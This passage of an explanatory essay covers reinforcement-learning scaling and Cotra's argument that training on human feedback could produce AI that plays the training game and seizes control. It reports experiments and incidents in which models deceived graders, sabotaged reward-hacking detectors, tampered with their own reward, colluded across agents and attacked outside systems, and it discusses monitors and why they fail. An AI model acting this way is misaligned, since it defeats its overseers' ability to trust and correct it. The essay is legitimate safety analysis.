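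Developers can get around this by combining tasks into ones that are only slightly too hard. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the model needed the answer to the first to solve the second, then tested the model on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after training on ordinary problems, and one with 30 billion scored 78.4%, compared with 58.5%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

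Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used the game Countdown to study which combinations a model learns first. In Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3 and 4 and a target of 20, one answer is (2 + 3) × 4. After training, the model could handle more numbers than it had practised with and formulas of shapes it had not seen. It learned balanced formulas such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones, and remained unreliable on formulas with most of their operations on the right-hand side, such as a − (b × (c + d)).

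Both sides of the dispute can be right about the same model. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that small gains per step multiply over a long task, as they did for the model that learned to check its work. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes a 200-step task about once in 28,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. Raising the success rate per step to 99% raises the success rate for the whole task to 13%. The model can now do a task it could not do in practice before, even though its old skills have only become more reliable.

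A 2026 review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describes a similar middle position as the current consensus, which is that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens a model's choices on problems it already solves and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its abilities. This fits Cotra's plan to arrange tasks in a curriculum, since each round of training could bring slightly harder tasks within the model's reach. However, the experiments cover only a step or two beyond the base model's abilities, and Alex would need many such steps.

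### At most one bit per attempt

Even if reinforcement learning can keep adding abilities, it may do so very slowly. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues this in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). If the reward depends only on whether an attempt passes or fails, the model learns the answer to one yes-or-no question, however long the attempt took.

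Information theory measures this in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the model passes with probability p, the result is worth on average

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a success rate of 50% this is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit, the maximum. At 2% it is 0.02 × 5.64 + 0.98 × 0.029, or about 0.14 bits, because failure was already expected.

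In pretraining, by contrast, the model finds out at every token whether it predicted the text correctly. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 could carry about 16 bits. Most tokens are partly predictable, so Ord puts the real figure at about 3 bits for most of pretraining. For 100,000 tokens, the comparison is:

| Source of the signal | Bits in total | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
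| One attempt, 50% success rate | 1 | 0.00001 |
| One attempt, 2% success rate | 0.14 | 0.0000014 |
| Prediction of 100,000 tokens | About 300,000 | About 3 |

The gap widens as tasks grow longer. An agent that works through a million tokens before it learns the result gets a tenth as much information per token as in the table. Ord thinks this will make models narrower. Pretraining taught them about fashion and Ming dynasty politics without anyone aiming for either, but a few bits of information from programming tasks may teach them little except programming. Results from experiments on transfer between fields are too mixed to settle this.

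Ord acknowledges that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that it may learn much less than the limit in pretraining. He also notes that the bits differ in value. Many of those in pretraining concern the exact wording of text such as hasty comments on a discussion board, while the single bit at the end of a programming task indicates whether the model's approach worked.

The passes and fails from the roughly 750,000 attempts in Xiaomi's run could have supplied at most 750,000 bits, which would fit in a 100-kilobyte file, yet the larger model gained 14 points on long programming tasks. The run's AI graders supplied some further information, but hardly enough to bring the total close to what pretraining supplies. In principle, 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one option out of a million, so a few bits can improve a model a lot if it already has the skills and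 only needs to learn which to use.

Developers can also get more than one bit of information from an attempt. A rubric with ten items gives up to ten bits, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi use specialist teacher models to correct the model they are training at every token. Alex would also learn from its predictions of the next screen image, so it could learn from an unexpected error message immediately, even if the project took another month to fail.

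### Ten thousand times the computation

Ord's other argument starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which show its score on the AIME mathematics competition rising with computation. The score rose from about 20% to 80% when o1 used 100 times as much computation to answer each question, and from about 33% to 66% when OpenAI used 100 times as much computation for reinforcement learning.

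In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord concluded that training needs twice as many tenfold increases in computation as use does for the same improvement. To match a 100-fold increase in computation at use, reinforcement learning would have to grow about 10,000-fold. That figure is rounded; the slope in the o1 chart, taken literally, implies about 4,000-fold, which hardly changes the argument. Ord found a similar slope in a later chart for o1 and o3, where the score rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training.

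Such increases were cheap at first because reinforcement learning made up so little of the total training cost. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the cost of pretraining, or by about 9%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought xAI had reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025 and that its rivals were not far behind. In November he expected another 10- or 100-fold increase to bring perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability, after which progress by this route would no longer be cheap.

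Developers would then have to rely on letting models think for longer, which costs money every time somebody uses them. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord estimated how much this had already contributed to models' improvement. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with an earlier model that he assumed was its base. On three benchmarks, between 63% and 92% of the improvement came from longer answers and the rest from better use of the same number of tokens. The division is somewhat artificial, because reinforcement learning also taught the model to make good use of an answer up to 30 times as long.

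Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replied in February 2026 that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin. Ord read the slopes off a few points on one company's charts, and outsiders don't know the details of the training. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small part of the budget. Better methods can change the slope a lot. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, scores rose more than twice as steeply with one method as with standard GRPO.

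Epoch also says that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. At tenfold a year, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

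Epoch AI agrees with much of Ord's case, including that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely through longer outputs and that the newest abilities are expensive to use. Benchmarks may also exaggerate the fall in costs, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. Falling costs help Magma less than they would help a company selling last year's abilities, because Magma wants abilities nobody has yet.

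### Where the curve flattens

Khatri and colleagues gave developers a way to forecast the return on a longer run. In experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, they found that a model's success rate usually follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

C is the computation spent so far, R₀ the success rate at the start and A the ceiling that the rate approaches. M is the midpoint, the amount of computation at which the model has made half its possible gain. B is the steepness. A larger B means the model makes most of its progress over a narrower range of computation.

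Suppose a model starts at 25% with a ceiling of 61%, which was the ceiling of the team's best method, and that M is 4,000 GPU-hours and B is 2:

| GPU-hours | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 4,000 | 43% |
| 8,000 | 54% |
| 16,000 | 59% |
| 32,000 | 60% |

Doubling the run from 4,000 hours adds 11 points, but doubling it from 16,000 adds less than 2.

In the team's longest run, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. The team could also compare methods early. Some choices, such as whether to divide rewards by the standard deviation, mainly affected how fast the model approached the ceiling. Others changed the ceiling. In one comparison, calculating the network's last layer more precisely raised it from 52% to 61%. Longer answers also raised it, though the model learned more slowly at first. A larger model outperformed the smaller one using a sixth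 of the computation.

Reinforcement learning may therefore still produce gains after a curve flattens, because the ceiling applies to one model trained on one set of problems with one method. Cotra's recipe uses larger models and harder tasks, and a developer can't use the formula to predict how far those would move the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues also worked mostly on mathematics and tested on problems like those in training. A joint run on mathematics and programming followed the same kind of curve, but nobody has shown this for a mixture of tasks as wide as Alex's.

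*BroRL* (2025) reports that a model that had stopped improving began to improve again when training used more attempts per problem. ProRL, which used 16 attempts, had plateaued after 3,000 training steps, and further steps raised its mathematics score only from 61.69 to 62.02. With 512 attempts, the programming score rose by 1.48 points, twice as much as with further steps at 16 attempts, and the training took fewer GPU-hours.

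More attempts per problem leave fewer updates for the same money. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied how to divide a fixed budget, which is

total attempts = problems per update × attempts per problem × number of updates

A developer with a total budget of a million attempts and 32 problems per update could make 16 attempts at each problem and update the model about 1,950 times, or make 512 attempts at each and update it only 61 times. The best number of attempts per problem grew with the budget and then levelled off, at about 512 in one set of experiments. The extra attempts mainly made the model more reliable on easy problems, while on hard ones they helped it find rare solutions and solve more problems. Training can therefore have the effects that both sides of the dispute describe, depending on how hard the problems are.

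Those rules come from about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, trained with pass/fail rewards. The levelling-off point varied with the model and the problems, so a developer with a much larger model would have to find it again.

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (October 2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for predictable gains from more computation outside language models. They trained agents from scratch in two video games: Starpilot, in which the player flies a spaceship, and Craftax, in which the player gathers materials and survives. The average score did not rise smoothly enough to predict, so they had every pair of agents play the same levels, counted who scored higher, and calculated Elo ratings, as in chess. The ratings rose by about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for every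 tenfold increase in computation. On the usual chess scale, an agent trained with ten times as much computation as its opponent would win almost 80% of their matches.

The laws predicted the results of runs that used up to 100 times as much computation as the small ones, and the largest run set a record in Craftax. But the best network size did not grow steadily in Craftax, apparently because learning one part of the game interfered with learning another. Zheng and colleagues therefore argue that no scaling law will hold in every environment. Their agents were also tiny, and the largest run used about a millionth of the computation used to pretrain a leading language model. If interference between parts of one game can disturb the trend, training on a mixture of programming, biology and business advice might disturb it more.

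### Whether cost or optimisation has stopped progress

Cotra listed cost and optimisation among the ways HFDT could fail, but neither had stopped progress by late 2026. Optimisation has often failed on a small scale. Training runs have collapsed because of tiny numerical differences, overloaded a few parts of the network, produced less varied answers or stopped improving. Engineers found a remedy in each case, usually without a fundamentally new method. The best-studied runs have become predictable, but only on problems that software can check.

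The evidence on cost is less clear. Xiaomi spent only $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model, so companies with much smaller budgets than the leading ones can afford the method. In the year after Ord's forecast, the leading companies' models completed increasingly long tasks. This doesn't refute him, since he expected another jump or two, and the companies don't publish how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, pretraining or longer answers. Cotra worried about whether a large enough network would be affordable, and that also remains unresolved.

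Cost is most likely to become an obstacle on projects of the length she had in mind. At Xiaomi's price of about $3.50 per attempt, an attempt a thousand times as long would cost around $3,500, and a group of 16 would cost $56,000. With a 2% success rate and pass/fail rewards, the model would learn nothing from 72% of those groups.

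## How errors in the reward shape the model

Longer projects would also be harder to grade, and graders make mistakes even on short tasks. Cotra argued that a capable model would work out where its graders go wrong and that training would reward it for using this knowledge. She thought such a model would probably try to seize control once people could no longer follow what it was doing. Some steps in her argument are premises, and the others are inferences from them:

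| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Magma trains the most powerful model it can and takes only basic precautions against a takeover | Premise |
| HFDT makes Alex broadly competent and good at creative planning | Premise |
| Alex understands what it is, how Magma trains it and how its graders think | Inference |
| Alex plays the training game | Inference |
| Alex tries to seize control when people lose track of what its copies are doing | Inference |

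She thought a takeover was more likely than not if the premises held. Each inference depends on earlier steps, so a reader can accept that models will deceive their graders and still reject the prediction of a takeover.

### What Alex would know about its situation

Cotra used the term situational awareness for a model's related abilities to distinguish itself from the rest of the world, understand what shaped it, and predict how the people with power over it will react. She described these abilities as a spectrum. A simple video-game character shows no sign of knowing that anything exists outside the game. A laboratory mouse may grasp that people control its surroundings, but not what the experiment is about. A dog can learn that stealing food is safer when nobody is looking. Given the right prompt, GPT-3 could state that OpenAI had trained it, but it could not reliably predict a text about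 its own design. Cotra expected Alex to be more like a university student who knows exactly how a professor's politics affect grades.

She didn't think this would take any brilliant insight. Alex would read papers about machine learning, practise AI research and receive ratings from people throughout its training. Magma's staff would probably also tell it what it is, because knowing this would make it more useful. Hiding all the clues would mean keeping Alex away from much of the work Magma wants it to do.

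The evidence for this inference is now good. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) defined situational awareness as a skill that can be tested, separate from any question of consciousness. The researchers asked an early version of GPT-4 hard questions about its own design and training, and it answered 85% correctly without seeing examples first. It also judged without error which news articles were too recent to have been in its pretraining data. When the researchers removed the dates, it used other clues, such as a person's change of job. By 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could recognise that a question was a test and work out which benchmark it came from.

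### Why training would reward the use of graders' mistakes

Suppose Alex answers 1,000 questions and its graders hold a false belief about 50 of them. It earns 950 points if it always gives the true answer, and 1,000 if it tells the graders what they believe on those 50. When 2 of 16 attempts at one of these questions repeat the false belief, Xiaomi's formula gives each of those 2 attempts an advantage of +0.875 and each of the 14 true answers −0.125, so training makes the false answer more likely.

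This is what Cotra meant by an incentive to play the training game. Alex would make its behaviour look as good as possible to Magma's researchers, and would knowingly go against their intent when that earned more reward. The example doesn't show that Alex would do this knowingly, because a model that has adopted the graders' false belief also earns 1,000 points. Cotra's argument that Alex would deceive knowingly depends on Alex being right about many things its graders are wrong about, and needing the truth for its other tasks.

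Cotra described other ways Alex could earn reward besides exploiting false beliefs. It could flatter its graders, much as a barista earns bigger tips by being charming. It could also make Magma's supply chain more efficient from day to day, without managers noticing that the chain had become more likely to fail in a rare shortage. Cotra did not consider this catastrophic in itself, since employees and politicians do such things all the time. She worried that training would teach Alex some strategy other than plain honesty, and that the strategy could have much worse results when Alex had more power.

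Graders' errors can shape a model's behaviour without the model's awareness. Ngo and colleagues described a simulated robot claw from 2017 that people were supposed to reward for grasping a ball. It learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping. In 2024 Wen and colleagues found a similar effect in language models trained on human feedback. People had a few minutes to judge answers to reading questions and programming problems. Training made the models no better at the tasks, but people approved wrong answers more often, by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programs. Neither result shows an intention to deceive. The 2024 study also dates from a time when hurried people were a main source of reward, whereas developers now rely more on tests and AI graders.

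### Why she thought simple precautions would not be enough

The obvious remedy is to punish deception whenever somebody catches it. If a trick earns g extra points when it goes unnoticed, costs L points when someone notices, and has a probability q of being noticed, its average return is

(1 − q)g − qL

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 20, the trick raises expected reward if the chance of discovery is below 4.8%. If Magma raises the penalty to 100, the chance must be below about 1%. The larger penalty removes more deception but leaves the deception people are least likely to find. Ngo and colleagues made the same point, adding that supervisors may be unable to tell a better-behaved model from one that cheats more subtly.

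In the appendices on Cold Takes, Cotra considered several other precautions. In one, Magma could have Alex answer questions from third-graders while sixth-graders judge its honesty, then answer sixth-graders while ninth-graders judge, and so on. This might teach Alex that a better-informed judge is always watching. But Cotra objected that Alex would know the series has to end somewhere, and could aim to satisfy the best-informed people Magma can afford.

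Magma could also set traps, such as an apparent chance for Alex to change its own score, and punish Alex for taking it. Cotra agreed that uncertainty about traps would make Alex more cautious. But if Alex found a flaw in Magma's computers by using knowledge of hardware that no human has, it could be fairly sure that nobody had planted the flaw. To address this, people would have to keep up with everything Alex learns or find a way to read its intentions inside the network.

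She expected ordinary precautions to remove everyday faults. This was part of her worry, because Magma's managers would see a model that passed every safety test and feel they were acting responsibly by releasing it.

### From pleasing graders to taking control

In Cotra's story, once Alex is released, its copies do research much faster than people can. Magma's staff are soon like people from 1700 watching a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. They can no longer judge the copies' individual decisions, so they base rewards on broad results such as profits.

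People who control the rewards cannot always give Alex the maximum, because then training would have nothing to reinforce. If Alex is trying to maximise reward, it could get more of it by taking control of whatever sets the reward, once it is likely to succeed. It would then have to stop people from taking that control back. Cotra stressed that Alex would be generalising well in this case, since it would be applying its training to a new situation. Larger models usually generalise better, so she did not expect this risk to shrink as models grow.

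She thought it quite possible that Alex would want something other than reward, just as people want money, friendship and prestige even though evolution selected them for having descendants. Whatever Alex wanted, it could probably pursue it better if nobody could retrain it or shut it down. Even a wish to help people would be only partly reassuring. A helpful model would have had to deceive its graders to earn as much reward as a deceptive one, so rewards in the laboratory would not favour it over models with other aims.

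Many people have ambitions but would never use violence to achieve them, and Alex might have similar moral limits. Cotra answered that people almost totally controlled by another group might revolt without being psychopaths. If Magma's staff caught and punished a failed attempt by Alex, it might mainly learn to wait for a better chance.

This is the most speculative part of the argument. Unlike deceiving a grader for a better score, it requires Alex to have an aim that extends beyond the current task and is strong enough to override whatever Alex has learned about not harming people.

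### A version based on learned goals

Ngo and colleagues applied a similar argument to a pretrained model that then learns from human feedback on a wide range of computer tasks. They put more weight on the goals the model might acquire, meaning outcomes it consistently chooses its actions to bring about. In one experiment they cited, an agent was rewarded for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. Boxes outnumbered keys during training, so it helped to collect every key. When keys outnumbered boxes, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for, competently pursuing the wrong goal.

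A model is likely to learn whichever goals go along with reward most consistently. If graders make the same errors across many tasks, it may learn to be convincing instead of truthful. It may also learn to pursue the feedback itself, such as the number a supervisor records. Or it may learn to acquire resources for their own sake, because so many tasks require them.

A model that had its own long-term goal and understood its situation would have reason to behave well in training, because high scores would lead people to trust and deploy it, and training would change its goal less. Ngo and colleagues called this deceptive alignment. They expected the good behaviour to stop when it no longer served the goal, and until then each high score would reinforce that goal.

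Ngo and colleagues cited a 2024 experiment in which researchers deliberately taught models to behave well in training and badly when the date suggested they were in use. In the largest models, the bad behaviour often survived safety training. This shows that ordinary training can fail to remove such a pattern, but not that HFDT would create one, since the researchers had put it there. Ngo and colleagues described this kind of reasoning as conjecture about things nobody had yet clearly observed.

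### Does a rewarded model want reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued that training a model with rewards need not make it want reward. He defined a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. If the task is eating pizza, such an agent would choose the reward over the pizza. On his account, reward strengthens whatever computation came before it, so an agent rewarded for eating pizza may come to want pizza instead. People who agree with him point out that neuroscientists know they could stimulate the reward centres of their own brains but don't.

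The takeover story faces a serious objection. Reinforcement learning strengthens only what a model has tried, so a model that never tries to seize its reward is never rewarded for doing so. In 2023 Turner limited this claim to a family of methods called model-free policy gradients. GRPO belongs to that family, so the objection still applies to runs like Xiaomi's. It is weaker for a model whose training data includes thousands of papers and stories about rewards and cheating, because that model may try to cheat or seize its reward without being trained to.

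In the discussion under her post, Cotra replied that her claim was about behaviour. She was agnostic about whether Alex would value reward for its own sake, and thought that many motives could lead it to play the training game. This answers part of the objection. On Turner's account, training that rewards cheating could produce a habit of cheating, but that habit might appear only in situations where the model can cheat.

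Another reader, who gave Cotra's points a better than 40% chance of being correct, thought the story was too confident about how Alex would behave outside training. The reader argued that some of what people want, such as not being overpowered or made unhappy, almost never conflicts with reward. These rules are simple and consistent, so Alex should learn them early, and a takeover would go against much of what it had come to want. The benefits of a takeover would also be far off, and Alex might have learned to discount the future as people do. Cotra replied that on nearly every complex task, a model could do slightly better by thinking about the reward and being a little less than candid. If so, training would constantly push the model towards small deceptions. It is less clear why these would weaken a strong aversion to harming people, which training would keep rewarding.

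### Is honesty easier to learn?

Saying what it believes might be simpler for a model than keeping one set of beliefs and presenting another. Graders would also catch clumsy tricks early in training, and the model might acquire a lasting dislike of such tricks. Similarly, most people whose parents taught them not to steal don't steal as adults, even when they could get away with it.

In her answers on Cold Takes, Cotra said that honesty might win if it earned almost as much reward as lying, but she expected the gap to be large. People lie when enough depends on it, as undercover agents do. She also thought the comparison with children was misleading, because Alex would know a lot about rewards and training before reinforcement learning began. Some researchers were hopeful because neural networks have often generalised better than theory predicted. Cotra replied that she was worried precisely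 because training is surprisingly good at finding models that earn high reward.

She also described a kind of experiment that would change her mind:

1. Show that a pretrained model has some ability, such as recognising the colour red.
2. Choose rewards that should encourage it to use that ability, for example by rewarding it whenever it approaches something red.
3. Predict that it will do something else instead, such as approach purple objects, because training has a bias in that direction.
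4. Show that the prediction was right.

She would want many such successes in different areas, because she thought that anyone who expects a powerful model not to play the training game is claiming to know a particular way in which training falls short of the highest reward. In the discussion she suggested another test, in which a model learns to pursue red things and then gets rewards for pursuing blue ones. If it kept pursuing red, she would find it more plausible that early honesty could last, but she doubted that sceptics would accept the test as fair.

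The standard is demanding and puts the burden of proof on the optimists. Someone could equally ask Cotra to predict in advance which deceptive strategy a given set of rewards will produce. She said in 2022 that existing experiments had barely changed her view because the models of the time lacked the awareness to play the training game, but that is no longer a good reason to set experiments aside.

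### Training on rewards with known faults

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic published an experiment testing whether learning to cheat affects a model's other behavior. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in some of the company's real training environments where those methods worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers' aims and cooperating with malicious users. It tried to sabotage code for detecting reward hacking in 12% of the cases where they asked it to work on such code. Ordinary safety training in conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

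When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. The wider misbehaviour therefore seems to depend partly on what the model learns about itself when it breaks a rule.

After the security incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic's researchers trained a model the size of the company's Opus models on 80 production environments that they knew to be open to cheating. They considered this a plausible stand-in for a real training run whose developers had made little effort to prevent reward hacking. In simulated tests, the trained model attacked outside computer systems to obtain answers, even after describing those systems as real. Before this training, the model made no unauthorised attacks. The trained model was also willing to tamper with its own reward.

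The model's written reasoning expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score. The model appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader and no way to gain reward by misbehaving. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task.

This comes close to the training game Cotra described, and it counts against a strong reading of Turner's objection because the model treated scores as a goal in themselves. It also partly supports critics of the takeover step, because the misbehaviour stayed within single tasks. A model with longer plans might hide them from such tests, but that possibility is not evidence that this model has any.

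### What the agents in the Hugging Face incident wanted

The most prominent real case involved OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills in July 2026. About 1,200 of them, which were supposed to work in isolation, found a way to exchange messages and help each other cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research found in the agents' records. Around 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Cotra, by then at METR, was one of the three investigators, according to beSpacific's copy of the full report (2026).

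The agents found a general way to cheat within hours. But they wrongly believed the automatic scorer would disqualify obvious cheaters, so they spent days trying to make their results look legitimate. They most often said they joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, even when they tried to alter the records of their own actions.

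This is direct evidence that capable agents reason about how they will be judged, act against their designers' intent to get a better score, and can work together to do so. Since it happened in a test, their concern with the score presumably came from earlier training. But they mainly tried to deceive a program, whereas Cotra's story centres on human graders. Some agents even ended their own attempts so that others could learn how the scorer reacted. A model that wanted only its own reward might do this only if it believed its attempt was already lost, as some of these agents did. At least one agent decided that the activity was malicious and did not take part.

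The setting also made cheating more likely than usual. The agents had been told to hack, and the investigators estimated that 30 to 40% of the target programs could not be broken into in the intended way. The investigation covered one week and about 1,300 records, which were too long for people to read in full. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 to analyse them, although GPT-5.6 Sol had accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The agents' written reasons may also differ from what drove their behaviour. With those reservations, Greenblatt's summary describes agents that broke serious rules to pass a test, and it does not suggest that they wanted power for any other purpose.

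### Whether developers can prevent it

Developers first try to remove opportunities for the model to cheat. For MiMo-V2.6, Xiaomi's engineers hid published solutions and had a grader inspect the code. They compared runs with and without the grader on programming tasks that another model could inspect, so the results provide little evidence about cheating that the grader cannot recognise.

A developer can also run a monitor during training and penalise the attempts it flags or leave them out of the update. In experiments with programming tasks that allowed cheating, both methods produced a model that performed at least as well as one trained where cheating was impossible, provided the monitor was always right. Less accurate monitors also reduced cheating. A monitor's consistent misses matter more than its random ones, because no penalty will discourage a trick that the monitor never notices.

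When Anthropic examined security incidents involving its own models, it could not identify a single cause, but it found that a fault it calls biased reasoning had become less common across successive released models. It hypothesized, with some supporting evidence, that newer training environments had produced the improvement. The finding covers only Anthropic's models and is not a count of reward hacking. Anthropic's audits before release had also failed to reveal how serious the problem was, and the company has since added tests aimed at it, including a hacking task with no permitted solution. The improvement may not extend to the whole industry, given GPT-5.6 Sol's record of cheating in METR's tests.

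Cotra expected that evidence of this kind would not settle the argument, because developers should find fewer and fewer faults whether safety training works or models learn to anticipate the tests. Nobody can safely test what a model would do if people were really at its mercy. So far, the known cases fit a simpler explanation than a long-term plan, since the models often wrote about their cheating in reasoning that investigators could read. This is somewhat reassuring about those models, but it doesn't cover cheating that investigators haven't found.

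## Why developers would take this route, and the other routes to advanced AI

Cotra expected AI companies to use HFDT despite its faults because it was the easiest way she could see to build transformative AI, the "path of least resistance". Her argument depends only on companies finding HFDT easier and more profitable than the alternatives, not on it being the best method or the only one that works.

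### Why the route is easy

HFDT lets a company improve its models without a scientific breakthrough. Its engineers can start with a working language model, add tasks and graders, and run a training procedure they already understand. If the model is still poor at biology, they can buy biology tasks. A company that tries to develop a new kind of network may spend years finding out that it doesn't work, with nothing to sell in the meantime.

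New tasks can also pay for themselves. Suppose a company spends $100 million on 100,000 tasks at $1,000 each, and the improved model brings in an extra $130 million. A research project that costs the same but has a 10% chance of success would have to bring in $1.3 billion if it succeeded to match that average return. The sales figures are invented, and a rich company can afford both, but the tasks are less risky and earn the money back long before the company has an artificial scientist.

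A company can penalise everyday faults with the same training procedure that teaches the model to program. Cotra thought this basic safety training would be enough to make a model commercially and politically acceptable, which would leave the company little commercial reason to look for a safer method.

Some of the people most worried about AI takeover helped develop training on human feedback. According to a reply in the discussion of her post, they did so because they thought human feedback was safer than fully automated rewards, because they needed it to work before they could test more advanced methods such as debate, and because it gave them a realistic baseline for comparison.

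### What developers did from 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and trained it in much the same way as InstructGPT. For about two years afterward, developers mostly used human feedback to make models helpful and polite, and relied on more pretraining for new abilities. This was the easiest route at the time, but it wasn't yet HFDT, in which models must also learn abilities from rewards.

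The change came in September 2024, when OpenAI showed with o1 that rewarding correct answers could make a model much better at mathematics and programming. In 2025 developers were buying training environments for office work, and in 2026 Xiaomi trained one model on coding, office work, design and security together. Each step reused most of the one before, as one would expect from Cotra's argument.

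The commercial part of the argument matches developers' choices less well. Programming tasks have many paying customers, but developers also started early with competition mathematics, which has few. Software can check the answers in both, so ease of grading seems to have influenced developers' choices at least as much as sales did. It also led them away from human feedback in the narrow sense, since tests and AI graders cost less than people.

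None of this proves that the route was better than the alternatives. Companies spent far more on language models than on anything else, so nobody knows what another method would have achieved with the same money.

### What other researchers thought of it

A machine-learning researcher doing a PhD at Cambridge raised one of the first objections to Cotra's post in a comment on the EA Forum. The researcher gave baseline HFDT an approximately zero chance of producing PASTA, Karnofsky's term for AI that automates science.

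To qualify as PASTA, a system has to do everything research requires, including inventing ideas and judging whether they are good. The researcher thought these two skills needed general intelligence. They are also hard to train, because good feedback is difficult to give, rewards are rare and episodes may be extremely long. Reinforcement learning from human feedback had worked in restricted settings with short episodes and frequent, accurate rewards. On this view, HFDT might produce a research assistant that writes draft papers or runs a laboratory robot, but people would still have to do the rest of the research.

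The researcher added that most machine-learning researchers had the same doubts, and based this claim on conversations with academics and some people at DeepMind and Google Brain. Someone at OpenAI replied that they had never met a researcher who had these doubts, but admitted that few were likely to work at OpenAI. Both were describing the people around them, so neither comment is strong evidence about the field as a whole.

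Another commenter, Xander123, thought the evidence was too weak to justify odds near zero, because it rested mostly on the expectation that hard tasks would stay hard as models grew. In fields such as mathematics, checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, so feedback need not be a problem. According to a further reply, someone could have used the same reasoning five years earlier, when the transformer was new, to list things language models would never do, but the models had since done many of them.

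The researcher answered that this reply could be used against any claim that a breakthrough is needed. The original transformer paper had also compared a small model with a large one and found the large one much better. Early work on human feedback offered no similar sign that scale would solve the problem of rare rewards and long episodes.

Four years later, the objection's claim about rare rewards looks wrong. Xiaomi's model improved even though its attempts were very long and usually earned a single reward at the end. Mathematics has gone roughly as Xander123 suggested. The doubt about judging ideas looks more justified, since METR found none of the evaluations that models designed in 2026 useful.

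The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had 24 experienced researchers write a report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and also surveyed 475 people. *Report on the future of AI research* (Smith, 2025) announced the results in March 2025. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence. The panel named weaknesses in long-term planning, continual learning and memory of past events.

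More than 60% also thought a system approaching human reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. It isn't obvious how to apply this to a language model that writes programs and checks its proofs in Lean.

The 76% figure is easy to overinterpret. About two thirds of those surveyed were academics, and respondents chose which subjects to answer questions on. AAAI (2025) warns of this selection bias in its chapter on AI that acts in the physical world, which only 31% chose. The question was also about general intelligence, which has no agreed definition, and AI could transform science without meeting every definition of it. Respondents also answered before developers had trained models on most of the environments described here, and before models could finish a week's worth of programming. The survey is good evidence that many researchers doubted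 the route in early 2025, but not that they still do.

### Many specialised systems

Drexler proposed a collection of limited AI services in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). One system might propose materials for a battery, another predict their properties, a third plan experiments and a fourth look for mistakes. Some services would build and improve other services, so the collection could keep getting better without any single system that pursues long-term goals.

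The strongest argument for narrow systems is that their jobs are easier to specify and test. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence of building blocks, and scientists can compare its answer with a measured structure. They don't need it to understand the economics of drug development. The Decoder reports that respondents to the AAAI survey also saw great promise in such systems.

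But much of research consists of connecting these jobs. If a material fails because of an impurity, someone has to realise that the property predictor didn't account for impurities, and decide whether to change the predictor, the supplier or the whole idea. People could do this, but they would limit the speed of the work. An AI coordinator that did it for every kind of project would need much of the general competence that Drexler's design was meant to avoid.

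Developers using HFDT have already adopted part of Drexler's plan for separate, specialized systems. DeepSeek and Microsoft AI trained specialists and then combined their abilities in one model, and a company can also give copies of one general model different roles. The plan would replace HFDT only if separate systems stayed cheaper or safer than a general model. So far, developers seem to find it more convenient to maintain and sell one model than dozens.

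### Learning from experience

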